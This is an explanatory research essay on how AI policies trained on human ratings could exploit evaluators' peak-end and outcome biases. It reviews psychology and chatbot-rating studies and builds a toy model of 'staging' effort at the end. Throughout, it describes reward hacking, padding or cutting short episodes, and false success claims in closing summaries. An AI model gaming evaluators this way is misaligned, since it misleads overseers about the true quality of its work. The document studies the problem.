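# How AI policies can exploit the weight human evaluators give to peaks, endings and outcomes

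## What does it mean to exploit the way people judge an episode?

Many AI systems learn partly from human ratings. A person watches a robot attempt a task, or reads a conversation or a coding session, and rates it. Training then adjusts the system to earn better ratings. Psychologists have had evidence since the early 1990s that when people rate an experience afterwards, its most intense moment and its last moment strongly affect the rating, while its length has little effect. A system trained to earn good ratings might therefore learn to do well at those moments and worse at the others.

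*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports the best-known demonstration. In it, 32 male students at the University of California went through two painful trials. In the short trial, each student held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while a hidden pump warmed the water to about 15 °C, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long one. A student trying to minimise his pain would have chosen the short trial, since the long one contained all the same pain plus another 30 seconds of discomfort.

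On a meter running from 0 to 14, the students reported almost the same discomfort at the 60-second mark of both trials (8.44 and 8.34). Over the long trial's extra half minute, it fell by 2.65 points on average. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11. When the experimenters repeated the study without the meter, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so moment-by-moment reporting did not produce the effect. On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but their choices correlated at 0.80 with remembered discomfort and at only 0.16 with remembered duration.

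A *peak-end judgment* is a rating that depends mainly on the most intense moment and the last moment of an episode. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, define *duration neglect* as little or no independent effect of duration on the rating. They showed students plotless film clips, some pleasant (a puppy with a flower) and some horrible (an amputation), in a short version or one roughly three times as long. The students moved a slider as they watched and rated each clip when it ended. For pleasant clips, the slider's peak and final readings together correlated at 0.78 with the rating. After controlling for those two readings, the study found a correlation between rating and length close to zero for both kinds of clip. The peak-end rule was only approximate even in this experiment, since the peak alone predicted ratings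 of the horrible clips slightly better than peak and end combined.

Fredrickson and Kahneman compared two accounts of how people rate an episode. In the first, which they call temporal integration, a person adds up the feeling over time, like the area under a curve. In the second, a person averages a few remembered snapshots and gives most moments no weight. Their data favour the second account. The long versions of two pleasant clips scored lower than the short ones, although the extra footage was pleasant for most of its length. The standard method of training AI on human preferences, however, assumes temporal integration.

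All these people were rating their own feelings, whereas an *evaluator* rates an AI's behaviour. An earlier study by Varey and Kahneman, which both papers describe, is closer to the evaluator's situation. Its subjects read another person's discomfort scores, supposedly taken every five minutes, and judged the episode as a whole. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8, though the only difference is five more minutes of discomfort. Doctors and nurses who judged patients' discomfort after colonoscopies also went by the worst and final moments. These are still judgments of suffering. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), found the peak-end effect large and robust, but the effect may not carry over to judgments of a robot's or a chatbot's work.

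An *outcome judgment* is a rating that depends on the result of an episode and not on how the result came about. It stems from outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision more favourably when it happens to turn out well. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) studied this bias by giving students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes, and asking how good the thinking had been. An episode's ending can differ in quality from its outcome. For example, a coding session may finish with a clear, friendly summary but leave the software broken. An evaluator who reads the summary and never runs the software will reward the good ending without noticing the bad outcome.

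### How ratings become training

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* is the usual name for training that takes its goal from people's reactions instead of a hand-written scoring rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave it the form on which much later work builds. It runs as a loop:

1. The *policy*, the rule (usually a neural network) by which the system chooses its actions, acts in its environment. Each episode yields a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions from start to finish.
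2. Software cuts short *segments* from the trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs. The person says which is better, or calls it a tie.
3. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each step a score, such that the scores predict the person's choices.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its steps earn more from the reward model. The new policy produces new trajectories, and the loop starts again.

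Training uses a reward model because people are too slow to judge everything the agent does. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, so the policy got nearly all its training from the reward model, which predicts the evaluator's judgments. About 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

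To fit that model, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 method for turning pairwise comparisons into scores, much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Write σ¹ and σ² for two segments, o for what the agent observes at a step, a for its action, and r̂ for the reward model's score of that step. The probability that a person prefers the first segment is then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

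The formula gives 50% if the two sums are equal, about 73% if the first is larger by one unit, and about 88% if it is larger by two. Training adjusts r̂ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) calls this the prevalent approach to learning from pairwise comparisons.

The sum inside the formula is the *return*, the total reward of all the steps. Using it to model how people judge assumes that every step counts equally, wherever it falls, and that a step's worth does not depend on what came before it (a *Markovian* reward). Under these assumptions, an extra unpleasant step can only make a segment worse. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that their equation could be read as modelling a person who is "indifferent about when things happen", and that other choices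 would also be reasonable.

Varey and Kahneman's two series show how far this can go wrong. If discomfort is treated as negative reward, the series 2-5-8 sums to −15 and 2-5-8-4 to −19, and the formula gives the longer series about a 2% chance of being preferred. If each series is scored by the average of its peak and end instead, the scores are −8 and −6, and that chance rises to about 88%. The exact percentages depend on the units, which are arbitrary, but which series comes out ahead does not, and people favored the longer one.

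Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, call the assumption of independent steps possibly "psychologically unrealistic" and name the peak-end rule as one reason. They built reward models with a memory that carries information from earlier steps to later ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) collects one score for a whole episode instead of summing step rewards. Other work still uses the sum, including to simulate human evaluators. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories and labels the better one by the difference in summed rewards. That is sensible for testing whether feedback can repair a faulty reward function, which is the paper's purpose. But the simulated evaluator has no peak-end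 bias, so an experiment of this kind cannot show what such a bias would do.

### From a biased rating to a changed policy

The worry that a policy might profit from peak-end or outcome judgments needs three things to hold at once:

- evaluators weigh the moments of an episode unequally, in a way that departs from what they actually want;
- the reward model inherits those weights when it learns to predict their choices;
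- the policy, in training, finds behaviour that profits from the weights.

Each of these could fail without the others. Evaluators who take notes or score against a checklist may weigh moments more evenly than people do when they remember cold water. Some unequal weighting is also correct. The last seconds of an aircraft's landing matter more than most of the flight, so a rating that reflects this is not biased. Early and colleagues likewise allow that dependence on earlier events may come from a cognitive quirk or from a rational preference that the model's inputs leave out.

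A reward model doesn't automatically inherit evaluators' bias either. A model that scores steps one at a time and adds up the scores has no direct way to represent "this was the last moment". It might still give high scores to things that usually happen at the end, such as a polite sign-off or a robot at rest in the goal position. Some training also bypasses the reward model. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on coding agents, calls a reward model of open-ended user intent a "static, lossy proxy" and instead takes its training signal from what users write to the agent during real sessions. Any bias in the users' reactions can then reach the policy without passing through a fitted model.

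How much a policy can exploit these weights depends largely on how much of the episode the evaluator sees. Christiano and colleagues showed evaluators clips of one to two seconds, which software selected. A policy that doesn't control where a clip ends can do little to place its best moment there. When evaluators rate a whole conversation or coding session, the policy does control the ending. Peak-end judgments should therefore be a bigger problem for long episodes with a single rating than for the short clips used in the method's early development.

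Early and colleagues come closest to stating the full chain. In a footnote they ask whether an agent trained on a reward model that has captured such a bias should "prioritise its peak and final reward rather than seek uniformly good performance", and they leave the answer to others. They give the example of a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers' star ratings and steers the schedule and budget towards the key moments of a trip. They present this as a use for their method but don't test it. The labels in their experiments came from programmed scoring rules about things like keys and charging zones, none of which included a peak-end bias. No published experiment seems to have trained an agent on real peak-end ratings and then measured its performance in the middle of episodes, so the evidence for each link in the chain has to be found separately.

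### Staging, good endings and plain failure

*Staging* means putting quality where the evaluator looks or remembers, at the expense of the rest of the episode. For example, two tutoring sessions might have five exchanges each, with every exchange scored out of ten for quality. A steady session scores 6-6-6-6-6, for a total of 30, while a staged one scores 3-3-9-3-9, for a total of 27. An evaluator who averages the peak and the end would give the steady session 6 and the staged one 9, and so would prefer the session that taught less.

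That definition covers only gains made "at the expense of" something else, so it excludes a tutor who teaches evenly well and closes with a useful summary. Kahneman and colleagues describe a doctor who could lengthen a painful procedure with an interval of milder pain whose only benefit is that the patient remembers the whole more kindly. This would be staging, because it improves the memory by adding pain. Stopping the pain sooner would be an honest improvement, and the researchers doubt that even the students who chose the long trial would have turned down a dry towel after 60 seconds. They still find the ethics of the doctor's case hard, because patients who had been through both versions would generally choose the longer one again.

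Plain incompetence can look like staging. An agent may do poorly in the middle of a task because the middle is hard, and end well because the ending is easy. *False success*, an agent's statement that a task is done when the state of the system shows that it is not, may also be an honest mistake. The test is whether the same system would have done better in the middle if it had been trained on ratings that weighed every step by its real importance. If so, the ratings led it to put less effort there; otherwise, the middle was beyond its ability. A single transcript can rarely settle this, so the useful experiments change how people rate while holding the system's ability fixed.

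Staging requires no intent to deceive. Training strengthens whatever behavior happens to score well, so the policy need not represent the evaluator at all. In the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues saw training exploit a gap in the reward model without the agent planning to fool anyone. When they fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training, it captured just part of the game's true reward. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

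## Do people who rate AI systems give extra weight to peaks and endings?

Alaybek and colleagues pooled 174 effect sizes in a meta-analysis of how people rate their own experiences. They found a correlation of 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661) between the peak and end of an experience and the overall rating people gave it afterwards, so peak and end account for about a third of the variation in ratings. The beginning, least intense moment, trend and variability of an experience had weaker effects, and its duration had essentially none.

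But the plain average of all the moments predicted ratings about as well as the peak and end did. People who weighed every moment equally could therefore have produced the same correlation, which makes it much weaker evidence of bias than it looks.

### How a fair rating can look like a biased one

Ratings can closely track the quality of endings even when the evaluator gives endings no extra weight, because moments from the same episode tend to resemble each other. A capable chatbot usually gives good answers both early and late, and a weak one gives bad answers throughout. Suppose an evaluator rates six-turn conversations and gives every turn the same weight. If the turns varied in quality independently, her ratings would correlate at 0.41 with the quality of the last turn, because that turn makes up a sixth of the total. If any two turns correlate at 0.5, the figure rises to 0.76, and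 if they correlate at 0.8, it rises to 0.91. (For n turns that vary equally, with correlation ρ between any two, it is $\sqrt{(1+(n-1)\rho)/n}$.)

*Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation* reports a similar result from a randomised trial in which 47 people finished an exercise test with two extra minutes at a lower workload. Their breathlessness at the end explained a little over a fifth of the variation in how breathless they remembered being, while their peak breathlessness explained 43%. Peak and end together still explained 43%, and the coefficient for the end fell from 0.41 to −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The end seems to have predicted memory only because people with a worse peak also tended to have a worse end.

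Cojuharenco and Ryvkin, in *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, show that choosing between experiences by their peak and end can be compatible with preferring those that are better on average. The two methods give similar rankings when people differ in how they perceive the same stimuli, and when impressions persist from one moment to the next. This is more reassuring for comparisons between existing chatbots than for training, because the correlation between moments is a property of the systems that people happened to rate, and training can break it. Once a policy learns to do well only at the end, its ending is no longer a good guide to its average quality, and its ratings depend on which of the two evaluators use.

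To find a bias, then, researchers need to put all the moments into one analysis, or change one moment and leave the others alone.

### Outside the laboratory

In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) tested the peak-end rule on everyday well-being. Their four samples included 1,889 people and 131,575 measurements. Participants reported how they felt during daily life and later judged the period as a whole. Peaks and ends influenced the later judgments disproportionately. The size of this influence depended on whether the question was global or more specific, and on whether "peak" and "end" meant a single moment, a day or a week. The wording of a rating form might therefore change how much an AI's final message counts, although the participants in this study were not rating AI systems.

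*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes some limits of the effect in a review of earlier work. The classic demonstrations used strong experiences such as ice water, endoscopy and labour pain. In three national samples, the duration-weighted average of people's feelings was the best predictor of how they rated an ordinary day, and they largely ignored how the day ended. Peaks and ends affected ratings made soon after an experience, but this influence weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks later. Reading a chatbot's answers is a mild experience, which suggests a small effect, but evaluators normally give their rating straight away, when the ending is still fresh.

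A small experiment with a word-learning app is closer to software use. In *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, 32 people rated how a learning task had felt. Their ratings correlated at 0.761 with the average of the peak and end, but at only 0.314 with the average over all pages. The pooled studies did not show such a gap. However, the participants reconstructed their page-by-page feelings afterwards, so the same memories may have shaped both sets of ratings. They also rated their feelings rather than the quality of the app.

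### What raters of chatbots did

The most direct test with AI comes from Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. Crowdworkers chatted with one of four chatbots for six turns each. After every reply, the worker marked whether it was engaging, human-like and interesting. At the end, the worker rated the chatbot as a whole on the same three qualities, from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged over the three qualities and fitted a linear regression,

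$$R = b_0 + b_1 q_1 + b_2 q_2 + \dots + b_6 q_6$$

where R is the final rating and q₁ to q₆ are the ratings of the six replies. Since all six replies enter at once, each coefficient estimates what a better reply at that position adds when the other replies stay the same. An evaluator who weighed the turns equally would produce six equal coefficients. Instead, the later turns generally had larger ones, and Smith and colleagues suggest a possible recency bias, meaning that workers remembered the latest replies best.

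I would expect some of this pattern even from evaluators with perfect memories.

 

Workers always opened with "Hi!", so the first replies were mostly greetings, which are hard to tell apart in quality. A chatbot also can't repeat or contradict itself until it has already said something. A worker's judgment of the sixth reply may include her view of the whole conversation, in which case it would match her final rating for reasons unrelated to memory. The sample was also modest, at about 68 conversations per chatbot.

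Rating every reply first might also have changed the final rating. Smith and colleagues note that collecting both kinds of rating on one screen could have made them agree more. For film clips, however, Fredrickson and Kahneman got similar overall ratings with and without moment-by-moment reporting, according to *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*.

In conversations with a definite task, the ending can matter because that is where the task succeeds. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) used 40 dialogues in which one person, standing in for the system, recommended films to another. Five crowdworkers read each dialogue and rated three selected replies, then rated the whole dialogue on a new page, with no way to go back. When the user accepted a film suggested in the final turn, that success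 affected the overall impression more than the preceding turns did, though the paper gives no coefficient. Raters also mentioned success at the end in 10.8% of the comments justifying their scores. They judged just over half of the dialogues inefficient because no suitable suggestion came within the first three exchanges, but about 64% of those dialogues still counted as satisfactory. This looks more like an outcome judgment than a peak-end judgment, since the user wanted a film and eventually got one.

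Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* that users gave extra weight to early turns rather than to endings. In their field study, 51 users brought their own questions to 25 people who played the part of a search system, which produced 1,131 conversations. After each conversation, the user rated every turn and then the whole conversation. The researchers used a weighted sum of the turn ratings to predict which of two conversations the same user had rated higher. Their predictions were more accurate when early turns got more weight.

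The improvement was small. In one version of the model, position weights raised accuracy from 86.6% to 87.8% with the users' own turn ratings, and from 66.5% to 68.0% with ratings by outside annotators. Chu and colleagues mark neither gain as statistically significant. The conversations averaged only about three replies from the agent, so "early" and "late" were close together. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general habit of judging conversations by their endings. Perhaps people give most weight to the turn that gives them what they wanted, which is often the first answer in a search but the suggestion the user finally accepts in a film recommendation.

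### Bad moments, recoveries and length

There is less evidence on peaks, and the clearest example involves negative ones. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 695 conversations between chatbots and 109 employees of a large technology company, who rated the empathy of each reply and then of the chatbot overall. Conversations with at least one "poor" or "very poor" rating scored 0.657 points lower overall on a five-point scale, a large effect (d = 1.142). The analysis controlled for the model, the topic and many traits of the user, but not for the average quality of the replies.

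That omission matters because one bad reply also lowers the average. Conversations had about ten turns, and participants considered empathy relevant in just under half of those turns, so an average conversation had between four and five rated replies. If one of those scored 2 instead of 4, the average would fall by about 0.4 points, and it would fall further in conversations with several bad replies. Averaging could therefore explain much of the drop, and the study doesn't show how much of the rest comes from extra weight on the worst moment.

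Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, analyzed about 2,100 conversations with an assistant that users had rated for satisfaction. They represented each turn as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Satisfaction was highest when a poor start, meaning a first reply far in meaning from the prompt, led into a stable conversation, and lowest when a good start gave way to abrupt jumps. Stability was measured over the whole conversation, so these results don't isolate the quality of the ending. In casual chats, the single reply closest in meaning to its prompt helped predict satisfaction, which the researchers interpret as a sign of "peak moments".

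*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a chatbot benchmark, cites this work for the claim that early turns disproportionately shape perceived quality. The claim overstates the results, in which the happiest users were often those whose conversations had started badly. The benchmark reports both a plain average and a score with special weights for the first two turns. But in its main configuration, those two turns get a weight of 0.10 each, and the other eight share the remaining 0.80 equally. Every turn has the same weight, so comparing the two scores can't reveal anything about early turns.

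There is only weak evidence that people give extra weight to peaks and endings when they rate robots. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), four people talked with a small humanoid robot and rated each turn. Their enjoyment averaged 3.92 during the conversation and 4.50 afterwards, so their final ratings were not simply averages of their earlier ones. One participant's ratings of the robot's strangeness rose from 2 to 5 over four turns, and the same person's rating afterwards was also 5. That final rating matches both the peak and the end, but it comes from only one person.

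Duration neglect doesn't fully apply to ratings of AI systems either. Gooding and Grefenstette found that satisfaction ratings were about 0.08 points lower for each extra turn. Chu and colleagues found that satisfied users had slightly longer conversations, averaging 3.15 agent replies compared with 2.62 for dissatisfied users. A conversation can be long because the user is struggling or because they are interested, and ratings seem to reflect the difference.

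All of these chatbot and robot studies analysed conversations as they happened. None moved a conversation's best or worst turn to a different position, which would be the cleanest test for a bias.

### When weight on the ending is rational

If evaluators do give the ending extra weight, they may have a good reason. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. If the reward function penalizes only the scrape, the first clip has the higher sum of rewards, so the standard formula predicts that people will prefer it. Most people would presumably prefer the second, because they can see that the car in the first is about to crash.

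Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Write V*(s) for the best total reward still obtainable from a state s. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment σ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

The first term is what the agent could have achieved from the start. The bracket adds what the agent earned during the segment to what it can still achieve from where it ended up. The probability that a person prefers one segment then depends on the difference in regret the same way it depends on the difference in summed rewards in the standard formula.

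Take an agent that loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal, and two clips that both start five steps away:

| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards during the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the start state | −5 | −5 |
| Value of the end state | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The two clips have equal total reward, so the standard formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret model gives the first clip about 98%. An evaluator who prefers the first clip is correctly giving weight to the end state.

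Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by having crowdworkers compare clips of a delivery van on a grid. The workers first learned the task by driving the van themselves, with rewards and penalties in dollars. The final dataset had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted them with a loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). These losses mean the models gave people's actual choices probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%, so the regret model's advantage is real but modest. Among pairs with the same difference in summed rewards, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with correlations of at least 0.3. That test combined the values of the start and end states in one number, so it doesn't measure the weight of the ending alone.

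Regret also separates good decisions from lucky ones. Suppose a gamble wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal chance, and refusing it scores zero. Taking the gamble is better by half a point on average, so in the version of the model for uncertain outcomes, it has zero regret whether it wins or loses. Someone judging by outcome would rate the same decision higher after a win than after a loss. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is worded.

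If two episodes start in the same state, have predictable results and run until nothing more can be gained or lost, the regret model gives the same answer as summed rewards, because the end state has no future value left to count. Regret can therefore justify extra weight on the last frame of a clip cut from the middle of a task, but not on the last moment of a finished task. A coding session falls between these cases because the user still has to use the software after the conversation ends. The state of the software therefore deserves weight, but the tone of the closing message mostly doesn't.

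Evaluators can also misjudge the end state. The regret model assumes that they can recognise the best behaviour, which Knox and colleagues say is less true where people lack expertise. Someone who can't read code may have to judge software by the agent's summary, so a good summary can earn broken software a high rating.

An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to vary when events happen without changing the outcome. For example, researchers could show two groups a video of a robot that clears a table, knocks over a chair and picks it up again. The accident would happen early in one group's video and just before the end in the other's, but both videos would have the same start, the same total reward and the same tidy room at the finish. The regret model predicts equal ratings, while a bias towards endings predicts a lower rating for the late accident. Letting evaluators replay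 the video on a loop, or asking them to rate each step as it happens, should shrink a difference that comes from memory but not change how much they care about the state of the room.

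## What would the best policy do if it were scored by peaks and endings?

A small calculation can show how much harm a given amount of extra weight on peaks and endings could do, however much evaluators really give them. The model below is a made-up illustration, not a published result.

An agent works through ten steps and has 10 units of effort to divide among them. Effort could be computing time or tool calls. The quality of a step is the square root of the effort spent on it, so four times the effort gives twice the quality. The true value of the episode is the sum of the ten qualities. An evaluator rates the episode by

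$$R = (1-w)\,\frac{q_1 + \dots + q_{10}}{10} + w\,\frac{\max_t q_t + q_{10}}{2}$$

where $q_t$ is the quality of step t, and w is the share of the rating that comes from the peak and the end. At w = 0 the evaluator averages all ten steps fairly, and at w = 1 only the best step and the last step count. An agent that spends one unit on every step has a true value of 10 and a rating of 1, whatever w is. No other division of the effort has a higher true value, but if w is above zero, some divisions have a higher rating.

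### Where the effort goes

The best policy for w = 0.5 takes four steps to find.

1. Make the last step the best one, so that it counts as both peak and end. This beats having a separate peak. At w = 1, for instance, spending all 10 units on the last step gives a rating of √10, or 3.16, while splitting them between a peak and an ending gives each a quality of √5 and a rating of only 2.24.
2. Work out how much one point of quality adds to the rating. In each of the first nine steps it adds (1 − w)/10, which is 0.05. In the last step it adds that plus w, which is 0.55.
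3. Move effort around until an extra bit of it would raise the rating equally in every step. With square roots, this happens when quality is proportional to the weights from step 2. The last step therefore gets 11 times the quality of the others, which takes 121 times the effort.
4. Divide the 10 units in those proportions. The last step gets 9.31 units and a quality of 3.05, and each of the others gets 0.077 units and a quality of 0.28.

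The same method gives the other rows of this table:

| w | Effort on the last step | Effort on each other step | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5.76 | 0.47 | 8.6 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 9.31 | 0.08 | 5.5 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.16 |

As w rises, the rating more than triples while the true value falls by two thirds. Someone who saw only the ratings would think the agent was improving.

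The best policy's rating is $\sqrt{1+9w^2}$, and its true value is 10 divided by that number. Because w is squared, a small bias does very little harm. At w = 0.05, the agent loses only about 1% of the true value. The chatbot studies don't determine w, so they can't show whether real evaluators' bias is small enough to be harmless.

The same bias loses a larger share of the possible value in longer episodes. With n steps and n units of effort, the best policy keeps a fraction $1/\sqrt{1+(n-1)w^2}$ of that value. At w = 0.2, that is 86% for ten steps and 45% for a hundred. As episodes get longer, the extra weight on the ending stays the same while every other step's share of the average shrinks, so neglecting any one of those steps lowers the score less.

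These results depend on two of the model's assumptions. The first is that effort has diminishing returns. If quality rose in direct proportion to effort, the true value would be 10 however the agent divided its effort, and moving effort to the end would harm nobody. The second is that the agent can put its best moment at the very end, which some tasks don't allow. If the peak has to come earlier, the best policy at w = 0.5 has a true value of 7.1 and a rating of 1.41, so it does less harm and gains less. Designers of services face a similar question about where to put the best activity. *A Theory of Interior Peaks* notes that earlier theory put it at the beginning or the end, while empirical studies often found that the ideal sequence has it in between.

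### Padding, stopping early and spreading harm

So far the number of steps has been fixed, but a policy that also controls when the episode ends can raise its score without moving any effort. Varey and Kahneman's pain series 2-5-8 has a peak-end pain score of 8. Adding a 4 at the end lowers the score to 6, and adding a 1 after that lowers it to 4.5, although total pain rises from 15 to 20. This breaks the rule that Kahneman and colleagues call temporal monotonicity, which says that extra pain at the end can only make an episode worse and extra pleasure can only make it better. Doctors later tested the effect of adding a milder ending in a colonoscopy trial.

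A policy would add the painful tail only when it had to go through more unpleasant steps to reach a mild ending. If it could simply stop the pain, it would do that instead, because the series 2-5-8-0 scores 4, which is better than 4.5, and adds no pain.

When an experience is good, peak-end scoring rewards stopping too early. Suppose a tutor gives two explanations of quality 6 and 9, for a peak-end score of 9. A practice exercise of quality 5 would help the student and raise the total from 15 to 20, but it would lower the score to 7. A policy trained on such scores would end the lesson after the second explanation.

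The incentive to pad or cut short an episode may remain even if the peak-end rule turns out to be wrong for AI. The added tail also lowers the average pain, from 5 to 4, and the practice exercise lowers the average quality of the lesson. An evaluator who averaged every moment equally would therefore still reward the mistakes of adding the tail and dropping the exercise.

Peak-end scores also favour harm that is spread thinly. Suppose two coding agents each work through ten steps. One wastes five minutes of the user's time in a single step before the last and none in the others. Its peak-end score for harm is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. The other wastes one minute in every step and scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The evaluator judges the first agent worse, although it wasted half as much time. A third agent that wasted one minute in each of a hundred steps would also score 1.

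An evaluator who gives some weight to the average would get this comparison right more often. In the formula above, with harm in place of quality, the single large loss scores 0.5 + 2w and the ten small ones score 1, so the evaluator ranks them wrongly only if w is above 0.25. Evaluators who judge by outcomes have a different problem, which is that they miss risks that rarely lead to harm.

### How an agent can plan for a peak

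Standard reinforcement learning methods aren't designed to pursue a peak, because they assume that rewards add up. They estimate the value of a state as the next reward plus the value of the state that follows, a relation called the Bellman equation. The highest reward in an episode isn't a sum, and how much a new reward raises it depends on the rewards the agent has already received.

The solution is to include the highest reward so far in the state. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example in which an agent receives a reward of 6, then chooses between a gamble that gives 12 or 0 and a safer option that gives 9 or 7, with equal chances in each case. An agent that adds up its rewards should take the safer option, which averages 8 against the gamble's 6. If only the maximum counts, the agent should gamble. Because it already has a 6, the gamble leaves it with a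 maximum of 12 or 6, which averages 9, while the safer option still averages 8. Without the first reward in its state, the agent would value the gamble at only 6 and wrongly choose the safer option.

The example also shows why a peak-end policy might neglect the middle of an episode. Once the agent has reached a peak, a later bad moment can't lower it. Veviurko and colleagues point out that their agent has no incentive to stay at a good spot after reaching it, since its record already includes that reward. They see this as an advantage, because the agent is free to look for something better. Under a pure peak-end score, the agent could also make little effort from then until the last step.

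A peak-end score needs only one addition to the agent's state, the highest quality reached so far in the episode. The agent receives no reward until the last step, when it gets half that maximum plus half the quality of the last step. This reward is Markovian because the enlarged state contains everything it depends on. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the same conversion, with some extra information in the state, lets standard methods find the best policy for many objectives that aren't sums. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) instead generalises the Bellman equation to other ways of combining rewards.

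Some ways of scoring an episode are harder to optimise than this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) notes that if the score can be any function of the trajectory, finding the best policy may take a number of samples that grows like $A^H$, where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps. With four actions and ten steps, $A^H$ is about a million. An evaluator who follows the peak-end rule would be easier to exploit than one with arbitrary tastes, because a single extra number is enough to represent the bias.

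Veviurko and colleagues tested agents that pursued the maximum in simulated robot tasks. In two tasks where an arm had to push or slide a puck to a target, their version of a standard algorithm learned to succeed, while the ordinary version failed completely. The researchers wanted the puck to reach the target, so ignoring the rest of the episode did no harm. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, used a maximum for a similar reason, because only the best molecule found matters in a search for drugs. Neither paper studied human ratings, but both show that an algorithm can learn to pursue a peak.

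In the effort model, the agent only has to recognise the last step and doesn't need to track a running maximum. Memory becomes useful when luck affects quality and the agent has to adapt to how well things have gone. A language model that can read the whole conversation so far already has most of the information it needs to do this.

### What the general theorems add

The unwatched steps of an episode are like the unmeasured part of a job in an economic model. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) describe a building contractor who divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and attention to detail, which she can't. They assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to ignore that part, so the best contract pays a fixed wage.

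The result depends on two assumptions: the contractor can shift attention freely between tasks, and he is willing to do some work without a bonus. The second assumption has no close counterpart in reinforcement learning. A developer can't solve the problem with a constant reward, the equivalent of a fixed wage, because it gives the policy no information about what to improve.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a related result for AI in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources. If the robot optimises until it settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum. If there are diminishing returns and those minimums are bad enough, the person ends up worse off than at the start, by an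 arbitrarily large amount.

If each step of an episode counts as an attribute, the first nine steps at w = 1 are the missing attributes, and their quality falls to its minimum of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a content recommender whose four attributes add up to the true value, while the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The effort model has the same structure, with ten attributes and a limit of 10. But quality in that model can't fall below zero, which limits the losses. A real agent could do worse than nothing in an unwatched step, for example by deleting a file the user needed.

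The theorem doesn't cover values of w between 0 and 1, because every step then has some influence on the rating. Wang and Huang (2026) treat this case in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort with diminishing returns, and responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the true goal. For each aspect of quality, they divide the weight that drives the agent by the weight the aspect deserves. In the effort model, this ratio is 1 + 9w for the last step and 1 − w for each of the others. At w = 0.5, the last step therefore has 5.5 times the weight it deserves, and each of the others has half.

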